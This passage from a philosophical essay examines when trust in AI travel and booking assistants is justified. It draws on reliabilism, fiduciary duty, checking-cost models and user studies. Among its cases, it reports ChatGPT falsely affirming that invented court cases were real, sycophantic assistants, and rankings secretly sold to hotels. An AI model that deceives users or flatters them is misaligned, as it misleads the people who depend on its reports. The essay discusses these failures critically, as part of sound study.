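Under a simple version of reliabilism, the man who liked the voice has a justified belief about the fare, because his assistant searches well and so the belief comes from a reliable process. This is too lenient, since he would have believed a bad assistant just as readily. Ferrario's later work, *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, avoids this result by also considering how users assess the system. According to the summary in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026), a user's confidence in a system is justified if it comes from a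 way of assessing systems that tends to match their actual trustworthiness. Reading the results of good independent tests may meet this standard, but going by the voice does not.

Both versions need a figure for how often the process succeeds, and the figure depends on which tasks one counts. Suppose an assistant has made 1,000 bookings and got 961 of them right (about 96%). Of these 1,000, 900 were for adults only, and it got 891 right (99%). The other 100 included a child, and it got only 70 right. For a family with a child, the 70% seems a better guide than the 96%, but the family is also going to the seaside, in May, on a budget. Perhaps only three earlier bookings fit that whole description. A broad class of tasks hides important differences, but narrowing it to capture them leaves almost no evidence.

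Philosophers don't agree on how to choose the class. In practice, users can look for features that make the assistant more likely to fail. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a model that is no more accurate overall than a coin toss but is right more often about some groups of people than others. Users who learn this pattern can sensibly trust the model in some cases and not in others. Such patterns can be hard to find in current assistants because, as Karnatak and colleagues note, a model may do impressively well on one task and fail unexpectedly at a similar one.

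Updates cause a different problem. Jacovi and colleagues quote the psychologist Robert Hoffman, who says his trust in many functions of his word processor becomes "tentative and skeptical" after every upgrade. A new version of an assistant may be a different process under the same name, in which case the 1,000 earlier bookings are evidence about something that no longer exists. Treating the new version as a different process would be too strict after a small repair, but not after a change of model or ranking system. Users often can't tell which kind of change was made.

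A reliabilist could respond by counting the developer's whole practice of building, testing and releasing assistants as the process. If a developer has released thirty updates and only one made bookings worse, users have some reason to accept the next. This reply is reasonable for accidental faults but works less well for paid rankings, because past updates are little evidence of what a developer will do once hotels start offering it money.

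### Proposals from 2026

Karnatak and colleagues think that the right thing to assess is a particular user's reliance on a particular output. They assume that the system is generally accurate and add three conditions, all of which have to hold:

- The system communicates the limits of its competence in a way that users can act on, and continues to do so when they question it (epistemic humility).
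- Users can inspect the evidence for an output, and challenge or correct it (epistemic access).
- The system doesn't discount people's knowledge or needs because of who they are (resistance to epistemic injustice).

Strength on one condition can't make up for failure on another. In the court case *Mata v. Avianca*, for instance, two lawyers filed a document citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, it said they were. Karnatak and colleagues count two failures of humility here, and argue that improving only the first answer would not have prevented the second failure.

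Their example for access is a study of legal research tools that link their answers to sources. The tested versions gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. Some answers cited real cases that didn't support their claims, which is harder to detect than an invented case because the user has to read and interpret the source. For the third condition, they describe an experiment that gave five models the same medical problem, presented sometimes as a patient's question and sometimes as a physician's. The models gave the physician more complete guidance. In one example, a psychiatrist got detailed advice on safely reducing a dose, while a patient with the same problem got a generic referral.

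The demand for access conflicts only partly with reliabilism, which allows justified belief in outputs that nobody can inspect, because a lawyer can read a cited case without knowing anything about the inside of the model. The two views still disagree about an assistant that is right 99.9% of the time on a well-defined task but offers no evidence for its answers. A reliabilist can accept reliance on it, but Karnatak and colleagues can't. For finding a cheap flight, the reliabilist seems right, since few people would want to inspect the evidence. Karnatak and colleagues are writing mainly about high-stakes professional work, where the rare mistake may be a disaster and somebody has to be able to catch it. They don't say how much humility or access is enough, which they leave to judgement and further testing.

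*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) proposes that whenever an agent makes a choice with serious consequences on a user's behalf, it should state the condition under which it would have chosen differently, in a form that someone else can test. Lumbroso is responding to evidence that explanations can make people accept an AI's advice whether or not it is correct. If an assistant says it chose a hotel because it was "perfect for families", the user has nothing to check. A more useful explanation would be that the assistant would have chosen the hotel next door if that had cost less than $150 a night.

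Somebody can then rerun the search with the lower price. If the assistant still picks the first hotel, its stated reason was false or incomplete, and a hidden payment is one possible explanation. Jacovi and colleagues' test is similar, but it changes the assistant itself and observes the user's trust. An assistant that favours hotels that pay it only when prices are close could pass the $150 test, and most families won't run any test. But a consumer group could run thousands, with small differences in price, and publish the results.

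## The view that trust depends on both assistant and developer

Manzini and colleagues hold that users trust both an assistant and its developer, and expect each to be competent and aligned with the user's values and interests. Their "developers" include companies, researchers and states. For example, if an assistant favours hotels that pay its developer, the fault appears in the assistant's choices, but the developer took the money.

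### Four conditions

On their account, an assistant is trustworthy if it meets two conditions, and it can meet them only if its developer meets two others. With their labels, and applied to the family's week by the sea, the four are:

- (a.1) The assistant has the capabilities to do what it is supposed to do. It finds a week in May for under $3,000 and enters the right dates, names and ages.
- (a.2) The assistant is aligned with the user's values and interests. It ranks hotels by how well they suit this family.
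- (b.1) The developer has the competence to build an assistant with those capabilities. Its engineers test bookings that include children, and they notice when an airline's website changes.
- (b.2) The developer has the competence, motives and commitments to build an aligned assistant. It can tell whether the rankings favour anyone, and it turns down hotels that offer to pay.

Manzini and colleagues give the example of an assistant that favours companies which paid for access. This assistant is not aligned with users' interests because its developer isn't. It does exactly what its developer wants, so hiring better engineers might only make the bias harder to spot.

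Another developer might want to serve families but have trained its assistant mostly on business trips, so that it keeps suggesting hotels beside conference centres. The family again gets a poor hotel, but this developer has good motives and lacks skill, and would probably be glad to hear of the problem. A complaint might lead it to fix the assistant, whereas the developer that sells its rankings won't fix its own unless complaints start to cost it more than the hotels pay.

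Users can trust an assistant that has no motives if its developer has them. Manzini and colleagues agree with Ryan that AI systems have no motives and can't truly betray anyone. They argue that we can still speak of trusting assistants because complex, opaque and autonomous systems leave users uncertain, and uncertainty is part of trust. But uncertainty can't be enough, since the weather in May is also uncertain and people merely rely on it. A better defence is that an assistant, unlike the weather, is developed by people who have motives.

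The claim that an aligned assistant requires a developer with the right motives is too strong when applied to a single booking. A developer that cared only about avoiding fines might still build an assistant that ranked hotels honestly. But the rankings would probably stay honest only while the fines outweighed what hotels offered for better rankings, which matters to a family that plans to use the assistant for years.

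### Trust in the people behind the assistant

Some philosophers hold that trusting a technology is a way of trusting people. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense ‘Trustworthy AI’*, reviews several versions of this idea. In an example from Gloria Origgi, a person's trust that a bridge won't collapse derives from trust in the people who built it and maintain it. A strong version of the view holds that only the people are real objects of trust, while a weaker version includes the bridge as well. Manzini and colleagues are closer to the weaker version, because they treat the assistant as an object of trust too.

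Nickel objects that derived trust can't fully explain our trust in technology. When he turns the ignition of his Honda, he relies on the ignition system to fire, and Honda's employees don't fire it. He thinks you can trust something to do a task only if you could rely on it to do that task, so he trusts the car itself to start.

The objection also applies to assistants, but it does little to weaken the view that users trust both the assistant and its developer. Nobody at the developer picks the family's hotel, so the family can't trust the staff to do that. But it can trust them to test the rankings and refuse money from hotels, which the assistant can't do. Nickel similarly writes in *Trust in engineering* that engineers "stand behind" the artefacts that other people rely on directly.

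A developer keeps more control over its assistant than a carmaker keeps over a car it has sold. Honda finished work on an old car's ignition years ago. Lange (2026) points out in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that developers still control an assistant's behaviour, persona and memory, and may revise any of them. The developer could change how the assistant ranks hotels between the family's search on Monday and its booking on Tuesday.

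### Alignment as integrity and benevolence

Manzini and colleagues' idea of alignment combines two parts of an older model of trust at work. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because you expect that party to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. They think three perceived qualities explain most of why one person finds another trustworthy. Ability is skill in a particular domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts you, apart from any selfish profit motive. Integrity is keeping to principles that the person who trusts you finds acceptable.

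In their example, a mentor of great integrity who knows little about the profession can't help an employee much. An able and honourable mentor who has no attachment to the employee may use the employee's confession of mistakes in whatever way helps the company most. A kind mentor who lacks ability may damage the employee's career by not knowing whom to tell about what. Each quality comes in degrees and can vary independently of the others.

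Ability corresponds to competence, and alignment covers both integrity and benevolence. But an assistant can have one of those two without the other. An assistant that labels every sponsored hotel and strictly follows its published rules, but makes no effort to suit the family, does well on integrity and badly on benevolence. Another that gets the family a refund by falsely telling the airline that the child is ill serves the family's interests, but few people would call it honest. Describing both as "partly aligned" leaves out what a user would most want to know, which is the quality each one lacks.

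A strict standard of benevolence is also hard for a company to meet. Mayer and colleagues exclude profit motives from benevolence, but a commercial developer mostly serves its users because that pays. Manzini and colleagues describe benevolence more loosely, as a match between the two parties' intentions and motives, so a company that earns money only when families like their holidays could qualify. This looser description seems more sensible for companies, but it means that users who trust a developer are partly trusting its business model.

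Researchers can ask users about the three qualities separately. In the questionnaire from *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), a study of an AI assistant on Reddit, people say whether they agree that the assistant has their best interests in mind, that it is honest, and that it has the expertise to analyse a post. These statements are all about the assistant, so someone could agree with every one while thinking poorly of the company that runs it.

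### How the expectations go wrong

Users can overestimate or underestimate an assistant's competence. Marketing and press coverage may exaggerate what an assistant can do, and Manzini and colleagues cite evidence that people see more autonomous systems as more competent. Chatbots also tend to produce text that sounds believable even when it is nonsense. Over-trust is a particular problem in high-risk tasks that the user knows little about, such as managing money, because the user can't tell when to object, as they could if an assistant booked a hotel in the wrong town.

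People who remember an older version of an assistant may underestimate what an update has added, which might include making payments or imitating the user's voice on the telephone. Someone who still thinks of the assistant as a tool for recommending holiday destinations may not think to limit what it can do with a credit card.

Users can also overrate the developer's competence, a mistake that Manzini and colleagues think researchers often neglect. This mistake matters more as people come to depend on assistants for essentials such as living independently. A company that is very good at building language models may know little about what a disabled traveller needs from a hotel, so Manzini and colleagues want developers to learn from users and work with specialists.

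Misplaced trust in an assistant's alignment often starts with feelings. Users can become attached to an assistant with human-like features even when they know it is a machine. The assistant's role can also mislead them. Someone who asks it for medical advice may expect the commitment to their health that a doctor's professional duties require.

An assistant may be misaligned by accident. Manzini and colleagues imagine a medical assistant whose developer trained it on a Reddit forum where non-experts discuss illness. Its advice sounds compelling but is unsafe, which the developer never intended. Users who trust an assistant too much may also tell it sensitive information that criminals could later use for fraud.

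In other cases the developer's aims compete with the user's. Developers have good commercial reasons to please users, but they may also want income from other sources, and users can't easily find out what the company has designed the assistant to optimise. Gernot Rieder, Judith Simon and Pak-Hang Wong, whose work Freiman summarises, would require disclosure of a system's goals, including financial interests. Disclosure would have helped the careful user whose assistant began selling places in its rankings, but it would have been less useful to the man who liked the voice unless he read it.

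A flaw in an assistant can also begin by accident and persist for commercial reasons. Training an assistant on people's approval can make it sycophantic, so that it praises whichever hotel the user already likes. Lange regards user satisfaction as an imperfect measure of users' interests, and treats a developer's reliance on it as initially a failure of competence. It can become a failure of loyalty if the developer knows about the problem but does not fix it because people would then use the product less.

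### Evidence at three levels

To help users tell when their trust is justified, Manzini and colleagues want evidence of safeguards at three levels:

- AI assistant design: the developer works to prevent accidental misalignment, tests the assistant throughout development, and studies how people use it, including which features give them false ideas about it.
- Organisational practices: the developer publishes principles that it commits to, sets up internal review, has an independent internal team test its models, protects users' data, and monitors the assistant after release.
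- Third-party governance: regulators, auditors, standards bodies and civil society groups check the developer's own monitoring, hold it to account, and give users ways to seek redress.

They don't want developers to remove every human-like feature. A friendly AI tutor might encourage a child to work at calculus without misleading her about its abilities.

Each level makes up for a weakness in the one before. Good design can't anticipate everything that happens once many people use a product. For example, two users' assistants might compete for the same concert tickets, and one could commit first and force the other into a worse choice. Developers therefore need ways to find and handle such problems after release. But they also have commercial reasons to judge their own practices leniently, so outsiders have to check them. Outside governance would likewise have to be the main safeguard against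 paid rankings, since the developer controls both the design and the internal review. Manzini and colleagues accept that documentation of all these safeguards signals trustworthiness but doesn't fully prove it.

### Whose values count

Alignment with the user is a doubtful ideal when the user's aims harm other people. For example, a father might tell the assistant to reserve refundable rooms in eight hotels and cancel seven of them on the last day. Complying would serve him but harm the hotels and the families who wanted those rooms. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a longer work by Manzini, Keeling and others, lists six kinds of misalignment, each of which favours the assistant, the user, the developer or society over another of the four. The eight reservations favour the user over society, and paid rankings favour the developer over the user.

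Manzini and colleagues leave open whose values an assistant should follow. It seems clear, though, that refusing the father's request wouldn't make an assistant untrustworthy in general. A crook can't trust an honest accountant to falsify his accounts, but that doesn't make the accountant untrustworthy. An assistant should presumably serve its user within limits that protect others, that is, with benevolence constrained by integrity. Mayer and colleagues' definition of integrity would need changing for this purpose, because it requires following principles that the trusting person accepts, and the crook doesn't accept the accountant's.

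When the likely harm is to the user, the user's values and interests conflict. The father may insist on the cheapest route, which leaves thirty-five minutes to change planes with a small child. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) describes a conflict between giving users good outcomes and giving them control, and says users may want an assistant to take more risks than its developer will allow. It contrasts a bungled dinner reservation, which harms only the user, with a self-driving car that drives recklessly to get its user to work on time. The assistant should probably warn the father about the tight connection and then book it if he still wants it, since a missed flight would affect his own family. His consent wouldn't excuse reckless driving, because that endangers other people.

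### Several companies behind one assistant

An assistant may have more than one developer. One company may build the language model, another may turn it into a travel assistant, and a third may supply the hotel search. Manzini and colleagues admit that their division into assistant and developer is simplified, and they discuss this difficulty as the problem of "many hands". The company that built the model may struggle to foresee every use, and the company that offers the assistant may have no access to the model.

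Suppose the hotel-search company sells placement in its results. The travel company takes no money from hotels, but its assistant passes on a biased list and the family still overpays. Every company with control over the result therefore needs good motives, and the travel company also has to be competent at checking its suppliers.

Lange proposes that duties follow control, so companies that share control over an assistant share the duties to its users. That rule is fair for a regulator who can find out which company decided what, but a family can't find that out, and shared duties let each company blame another. The travel company seems the right one to answer to the family, because it chose the supplier and could try to recover the money from that supplier.

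### Later criticism and alternatives

Manzini and colleagues could only speculate about assistants like those now in use. Lange describes people returning to these assistants over weeks and months for advice, work and companionship. The four conditions still apply, but researchers can now look for the failures in practice.

Some later criticism concerns who defines trustworthiness. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences, one of which had published Manzini and colleagues' work. They found that researchers often put technical precision ahead of social and ethical questions, and that the meaning of trustworthiness depends on who has the power to define it. Manzini and colleagues' account avoids the narrow technical focus by including companies and regulators. It is more open to the criticism about power,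 because employees of one developer were setting the terms on which users should trust developers. Still, their conditions are demanding enough that a developer that sold its rankings would fail them.

In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) reject the idea that a system can become trustworthy by meeting standards. They draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which relationships make people who they are, and treat trust as a moral relationship that grows over time. They want developers to work with communities throughout an AI system's life. They mainly criticize the European Union's approach, but their objection also applies to the four conditions, because a developer could try to meet them without talking to anyone its assistant affects. Manzini and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, since they recommend involving affected communities and acknowledge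 that their account builds on Western philosophy.

The relational view is most helpful for deciding what alignment should include. The four conditions refer to "users", but a holiday affects everyone who goes on it, and an assistant that knows only the account holder's tastes may book a week that is too tiring for his mother. Developers might learn whose needs matter by asking families how they plan trips together. But a long and friendly relationship doesn't show that an assistant deserves trust, and it could make selling the rankings more profitable.

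Lange starts instead from what developers owe users, and argues that developers can be fiduciaries. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, exercises judgement over another person's important interests and has to put those interests first. If a developer designs an assistant to present itself as acting for the user, Lange thinks this amounts to an undertaking to act for the user, even if the terms of service deny it. The developer then owes the user loyalty, care, good faith when it revises the assistant, and candour about facts that matter to the user.

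A trustee who invests a client's money in a venture she profits from does wrong even if the venture succeeds. By the same reasoning, a developer that lets hotels' payments influence its rankings wrongs the family even if the hotel is excellent. Lange holds that a developer must stop the activity if it can neither remove such a conflict of interest nor keep it from affecting its judgement. This condition is easier to apply than one about motives, because an outsider can look for a conflict of interest without knowing what anyone at the company intended.

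Critics of earlier proposals to treat digital platforms as fiduciaries doubted that anyone could enforce the duties at that scale, and feared that the fiduciary label would crowd out stronger measures. Lange responds by offering the duties as a complement to regulation and limiting them to extended use, where reliance builds over time. The careful user has a good claim to this protection after four trips. The man who installed his assistant this morning already trusts it more than she does, but he may not have a claim yet.

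## Whether trust may go beyond the evidence

The man who liked his assistant's warm voice trusts it more than his evidence supports. That can be admirable between friends, as when someone stands by an accused friend before the facts are known. Some philosophers hold that trust by its nature goes beyond the evidence. If they are right, telling users to trust an assistant only as far as their evidence supports comes close to telling them not to trust it.

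Evidence can reduce a user's need for trust, because a user who knows what the assistant did has less to take on trust. Trust can also lead the same user to seek less evidence, because a user who trusts the assistant stops checking it. These effects are easy to confuse, and a developer that confuses them might treat its customers' silence as a sign that the bookings are good, when the customers may just not have checked them.

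### How evidence reduces the need for trust

Manzini and colleagues hold that the more evidence people have for their expectations, the less they need to trust. They write that in certain cases documentation can "largely replace" direct trust in developers, if someone explains it properly to the public. If a developer showed that its assistant has some ability, users would not need to take that on trust. They add in a footnote that some trust will always remain.

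This overlooks the difference between evidence about a result and evidence about the assistant. When the careful user compared her fourth fare with the one on the airline's own site, she found out whether that fare was good and no longer had to trust anyone about it. On her fifth trip, she can't tell from the four earlier comparisons whether the new fare is good, but they make it more reasonable to trust the assistant about it. Most documentation is also evidence about the assistant, so users usually still have to trust the assistant, but with better reason.

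Manzini and colleagues cite Kerasidou (2016), in *Trust me, I'm a researcher!*, for the link between evidence and trust, but that paper, which is about medical research, supports them less well than the citation suggests. Kerasidou argues that ethics committees, consent forms and trial registries have made researchers easier to rely on but have not made the public trust them more. Rules and penalties give researchers a selfish reason to behave well, whereas trust, on this account, requires good will. If you ask a friend to pick up your post and present a contract with a £20 penalty for forgetting, your friend may become more reliable, but you have shown that you don't trust them.

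Kerasidou nevertheless thinks that medical research can't do without trust, because no set of rules removes the participants' vulnerability. People who donate genetic material often give "broad consent", without knowing who will use the material or what for. A user who gives an agent access to her email is in a similar position, since no document can list everything the agent will do with next year's messages. This part of the argument holds even if trust doesn't require good will. Evidence can shrink the part of a task that the user has to leave to others, but she still has to trust someone with that part.

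### How trust reduces the demand for evidence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the sociologist Niklas Luhmann with the point that trust makes cooperation simpler by removing the incentive to check up on people. Several philosophers go further and treat not checking as part of what trust is.

Judith Baker argued in *Trust and Rationality* (1987) that trust resists counterevidence. Keren's *Trust and Belief* illustrates this with a friend whom you trust to hand out money to the needy. If someone accuses her of embezzling it, you will tend to disbelieve the accusation without first weighing the evidence for her honesty against the evidence for her guilt. Annette Baier wrote that trust is a "fragile plant" which may not survive an inspection of its roots, even if they were healthy. That is odd if trust is a belief, because reviewing good evidence for a belief normally strengthens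 it.

Keren explains both features with an idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. An order from someone in authority gives you a reason to do something and a reason to set aside some of your other reasons, such as your own opinion of the order. Raz calls this second kind of reason "preemptive". Keren argues that trusting people means seeing their trustworthiness as a preemptive reason against taking precautions. Looking for evidence that someone will let you down and rechecking your grounds for trusting them are both precautions, so someone who trusts avoids them.

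His main example is a shop owner who leaves an employee alone with a full till. If she turns on the security camera in case he steals, she doesn't really trust him, even if she believes he is honest. If she turns it on to make a training film, she shows no lack of trust. And if she is so nervous about him that she forgets to turn it on, that doesn't show trust either. Whether she trusts him depends on why she leaves it off. By this standard, many people who never check their assistant rely on it without trusting it. They don't check because they are busy or don't know how.

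Keren also points out that two people can't knowingly take each other's word for the same thing. Suppose Tim and Tom are doctors with the same patient, and each believes the diagnosis only because he trusts the other. Once either learns this, his belief has nothing left to support it. If each had examined the patient first, their agreement on the diagnosis would have been evidence for it.

Something similar can happen when an assistant asks its user to approve a booking. The user approves it because she trusts the assistant to have checked the dates. The assistant then goes ahead because it is designed to treat her approval as confirmation of the dates. The record appears to show two checks, but nobody has compared the dates with the school calendar.

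Keren thinks trusting someone involves believing that they are trustworthy, and that beliefs based on trust are justified only if this belief is. Its support must eventually come from something other than trust, so he isn't recommending blind trust. His argument for relying on a trusted source is that it makes you less sensitive to your own evidence but more sensitive to theirs, which is better when they know more than you do. An assistant that has compared four hundred hotels may well choose better than a user who has looked at three, and she might end up with a worse hotel if she overrules it. But the source must be honest as well as well informed, and an assistant that sells places in its rankings isn't honest.

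### The evidentialist reply

Evidentialists hold that people should believe only what their evidence supports, and that this applies to trust too. Trust that seems to go beyond the evidence may rest on evidence that people don't state. Jonathan Adler, an evidentialist, argued that people who accept a stranger's directions without checking aren't going beyond their evidence, because they have a lifetime of experience of people telling the truth about such things.

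The same reply helps with Baker's accused friend. Suppose that after twenty years you are 99.9% sure of your friend's honesty, and you hear an accusation that you would be twenty times as likely to hear if she were guilty. By Bayes' rule, the odds of her guilt rise from 1 to 999 to 20 to 999, or about 2%, so you can go on believing her without ignoring the accusation. Now suppose a user is 95% sure that her new assistant doesn't sell its hotel rankings, and reads an equally strong report that it does. The odds that it sells them rise from 1 to 19 to 20 to 19, or about 51%, so she would be making a mistake if she went on trusting the assistant as you trust your friend.

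Keren would object that trusting people don't weigh evidence in this way. In his example, a parent at a show has heard that Johnny was crying, and says that they can trust the babysitter, Sarah, so they should stop thinking about it. But an evidentialist can accept this description. For the evidentialist, whether the trust is justified depends on whether the parent's experience of Sarah gives good enough reason to ignore some crying, even if the parent doesn't review that experience at the time.

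Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, argues against the idea that the benefits of trust can be reasons for trusting. Her example is a drama class exercise in which someone shuts her eyes and falls backwards, and the others catch her. One person falls because she believes they will catch her. Another doubts it, but falls anyway for the good of the group. Hieronymi says the second person has entrusted her body to the others without fully trusting them. The more she has to remind herself of the benefits of trust to make herself fall, the less she trusts.

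Doubt is harder to override when the task is to believe something. If an accused friend asks you to believe that she is innocent, you can decide to act as though she were, but you can't make yourself believe it just to protect the friendship. If you noticed that this was your only reason, you would see that it has nothing to do with whether she did it. Similarly, if an employer truthfully tells its staff that trusting a new AI assistant will save the company money, they have a reason to use the assistant but not to think its answers are correct.

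*Giving the Benefit of the Doubt* defends the other side, holding that you can come to know that a friend accused of murder is innocent by believing her when she tells you so. This view has some merit, since she knows what she did and you don't. But a guilty friend also has good reason to say she is innocent. The paper's real-life example is a man who believed O. J. Simpson's denial before the trial, despite the evidence, and a civil jury later found Simpson liable for the killing.

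Hieronymi isn't a simple evidentialist, though. She thinks that if you believe your friend only because you have calculated that she usually tells the truth, you are treating her like "a good thermometer". Trust, in Hieronymi's view, has to rest on the friend's trustworthiness in a way that leaves you open to betrayal. A friend could seriously object to being treated like a thermometer, but it is much less clear that anyone wrongs an assistant by treating it this way.

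### Whether a product can claim a friend's benefit of the doubt

Even if friends may sometimes trust each other beyond the evidence, their reasons for doing so mostly don't apply to a product. One reason is that distrust damages the relationship. Keren imagines a Mrs. Barnes who acts as if she trusts her faithful husband but privately doubts him. If he found out, he could fairly complain, because a marriage is worth less to both of them without real trust. An assistant would have no such complaint if, as is commonly believed, it has no feelings. A user who books a holiday through an assistant while privately doubting it gets the same holiday as one who trusts it, and is better prepared if something goes wrong.

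Frost-Arnold (2012), in *The cognitive attitude of rational trust*, lists three kinds of reason for trusting someone without evidence that they will do what you want. In therapeutic trust, you trust someone in order to make them more trustworthy, as when parents leave a teenage daughter in charge of the house. This can work because she knows they are counting on her. There is little reason to expect an assistant to search harder because its user has stopped checking, and its developer might even become less trustworthy. If the developer's data showed that hardly anyone looked past the first hotel the assistant suggested, selling that top spot would become more attractive. Users who check and report mistakes probably do more to improve an assistant than users who trust it.

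Corrective trust is meant to avoid treating people unfairly, for example by doubting their word out of prejudice. It doesn't apply to software, though it might apply to the people behind it. Someone who distrusts an assistant only because its developer is based in a poor country should probably question that distrust. But they owe the developer only a fair assessment of the evidence, which may still justify distrusting the assistant.

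Coping trust, which simplifies planning, carries over best to AI assistants. A parent stranded at an airport at midnight with two sick children has a very good reason to take the first hotel the assistant finds. Hieronymi would say this is a reason to act without checking, not a reason to believe the hotel is good. With an assistant, the user loses nothing by accepting that distinction, because the parent can book the room while still thinking it might be bad.

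This suggests that a user may trust an assistant beyond what she has checked but not beyond what her evidence supports, which is a stricter rule than the one for friends. She then needs to decide which results to check. When she checks one, she doesn't fully trust the assistant on Nguyen's account of trust as an unquestioning attitude, or on Keren's account, but little is lost by that when the assistant is a product.

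### When a check is worth its cost

A simple model shows when checking pays. Let *p* be the chance that the assistant's result is correct, *L* the loss from an error that nobody notices, and *c* the cost of a check that catches every error. Without a check, the user loses (1 − *p*)*L* on average to errors. With one, she pays *c* every time and avoids that loss. Checking therefore pays when

(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*.

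Suppose a wrong flight would cost the family $100 to change, and checking the booking takes a few minutes that the user values at $3. If the assistant gets 95% of bookings right, errors cost an average of $5 per booking, so she should check. If it gets 98% right, they cost only $2, so she shouldn't. But if an error would cost $500, the average loss at 98% is $10, and she should check. The break-even accuracy is *p* = 1 − *c*/*L*, where *c* is the cost of checking and *L* is the loss from an error. This is 97% for a $100 loss and 99.4% for a $500 loss. She can therefore be justified in relying on the same assistant without checking for a day trip but not for a long-haul flight, where an error would cost more.

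Checking can determine whether the assistant is worth using at all. Suppose a correct booking is worth $5 more to the user than not delegating, and a wrong booking that she catches and cancels brings neither gain nor loss. If 95% of bookings are correct, delegating without checking gains her an average of $4.75 and loses $5 to errors, for a net loss of $0.25. With checking, she gains the same $4.75 and the check costs $3, for a net gain of $1.75.

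Real checks miss some errors. If the user's check catches only half of them, it is worth doing when half of (1 − *p*)*L* is more than *c*. When *p* is 95% and the loss is $100, the check saves $2.50 on average and costs $3, so it isn't worth doing. The table gives the average gain or loss from delegating one booking, compared with not delegating it.

| Chance correct | Loss from an error | No check | Check catches every error | Check catches half |
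|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $100 | −$0.25 | +$1.75 | −$0.75 |
| 98% | $100 | +$2.90 | +$1.90 | +$0.90 |
| 98% | $500 | −$5.10 | +$1.90 | −$3.10 |

With the weaker check, the user in the top row does best not to delegate. In the bottom row, the weaker check cuts her average loss from $5.10 to $3.10, but she would still do better without the assistant. The advice to always check the output is therefore incomplete, because a user who follows it with a poor check may feel safe while losing money on average.

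The model also treats the missed errors as a random half, which they probably aren't. A user glancing at a booking will notice the wrong month but overlook a hotel that paid for its ranking. A developer trying to profit from the rankings will do so where customers don't look, so the errors that get past the check may be the ones that come from misalignment.

*p* is the hardest number to find. The careful user has checked four bookings and found nothing wrong. An assistant that was right 98% of the time would get four bookings in a row right about 92% of the time, and one that was right 95% of the time would do so about 81% of the time. Her record barely distinguishes them, although she should check the second assistant's bookings and not the first's. To rule out an error rate of 3% or more with the usual 95% confidence, she would need 99 correct bookings in a row. Few families make that many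 bookings, so she has to rely on evidence from people who have seen far more.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Computer-checked mathematics is the limiting case of the model. Once a proof exists, checking it takes very little effort and catches practically every error, so *p* hardly matters. An AI system could produce a thousand bad proofs for each good one, and the checking program would reject the bad ones.

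Suppose an AI system proves a famous conjecture in ten million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Reading the proof at one line a second without a break would take a person almost four months, but nobody has to, because the computer checks every step.

Readers of the proof don't need to believe that the AI system that wrote it is good at mathematics or was trying to be honest, because Lean applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof. In this one respect, a check can replace trust in a system's competence and alignment.

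Readers still have to trust some other things. A bug in Lean's kernel, the small core program that does the final checking, could let a false proof through, though running the proof through separately written checkers makes this much less likely. Readers also have to trust that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the conjecture. If it is about prime numbers and someone has defined "prime" wrongly, Lean will verify a different theorem without warning. People can check this by reading the statement and its definitions, which are far shorter than the proof, and by having Lean list the assumptions that the proof uses. Readers who do none of these checks themselves are relying on the people who did them.

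Similar proofs can show that some software has a particular security property. Writing them by hand is extremely slow, and verifying one operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years. Since writing the proofs is most of the work, an AI system that writes them makes this very strong kind of check practical for many more programs.

A proof establishes only the property it states, under the conditions it states. For example, a proof might show that single-threaded programs built from a certain software library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It would not cover larger inputs or multithreaded programs, and a program that never crashes can still give the wrong answer. Users of a verified library have to know which property was proved and decide whether it is the one they care about.

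Most requests to an assistant, such as "Find a hotel that we'll all like," can't be checked the way a proof can, because nobody can state exactly what a correct result would be. Even an exact request may depend on facts outside the computer. A program can confirm that a hotel's listing mentions a cot, but not that there will be one in the room. A summary of a long meeting is hard to check because the surest way to find out what it omits is to go through the whole meeting, which takes up the time the summary was meant to save.

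Many requests do have parts that a simple program could check. For the week by the sea, it could compare the total with $3,000, the departure time with sunrise, and the names with the passports. It would catch nearly all such errors at almost no cost, so the family should want it to run every time, however good the assistant is. It could not check whether the hotel was the best one for them or only the one that paid to be recommended. For that, they have to rely on what they know about the assistant and its developer.

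## Whether users can tell when an assistant is competent

A family that can't tell whether its hotel is the best one available may still try to judge the assistant's competence from its past results and how sure it sounds. Psychologists have tested how well people do this by giving them AI advice that is sometimes, or nearly always, wrong.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also ask an AI model. In the first experiment (314 people), participants declined 36% of the questions without the AI and 6% with it. The second experiment (310 people) replaced the live model with recordings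 of its wrong answers, and the rates were 44% and 3%.

The researchers ensured that the advice would be bad by choosing details that online text rarely mentions and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got them wrong almost every time. Three stronger models often answered the same questions correctly, though all three failed on the hardest one, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. So the experiments don't measure how often AI misleads people. They also don't show whether advice that was usually right would make people just as likely to stop saying "I don't know", which would then often be sensible.

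The participants' trust may have been reasonable. Someone who has found chatbots good at trivia has some evidence for trusting one about films, and nobody warned these people that the questions were unusual. Their trust could have been justified but misplaced, like that of the careful user whose assistant began selling places in its hotel rankings. Their trust is harder to defend on questions they could have answered themselves. When nothing was at stake, people got 27.5% of the questions right without the AI and 9.2% with it, so many who used it must have got questions wrong that they would otherwise have answered correctly. Some of them were probably unsure enough to defer sensibly even then, but they didn't stay unsure. In the experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it.

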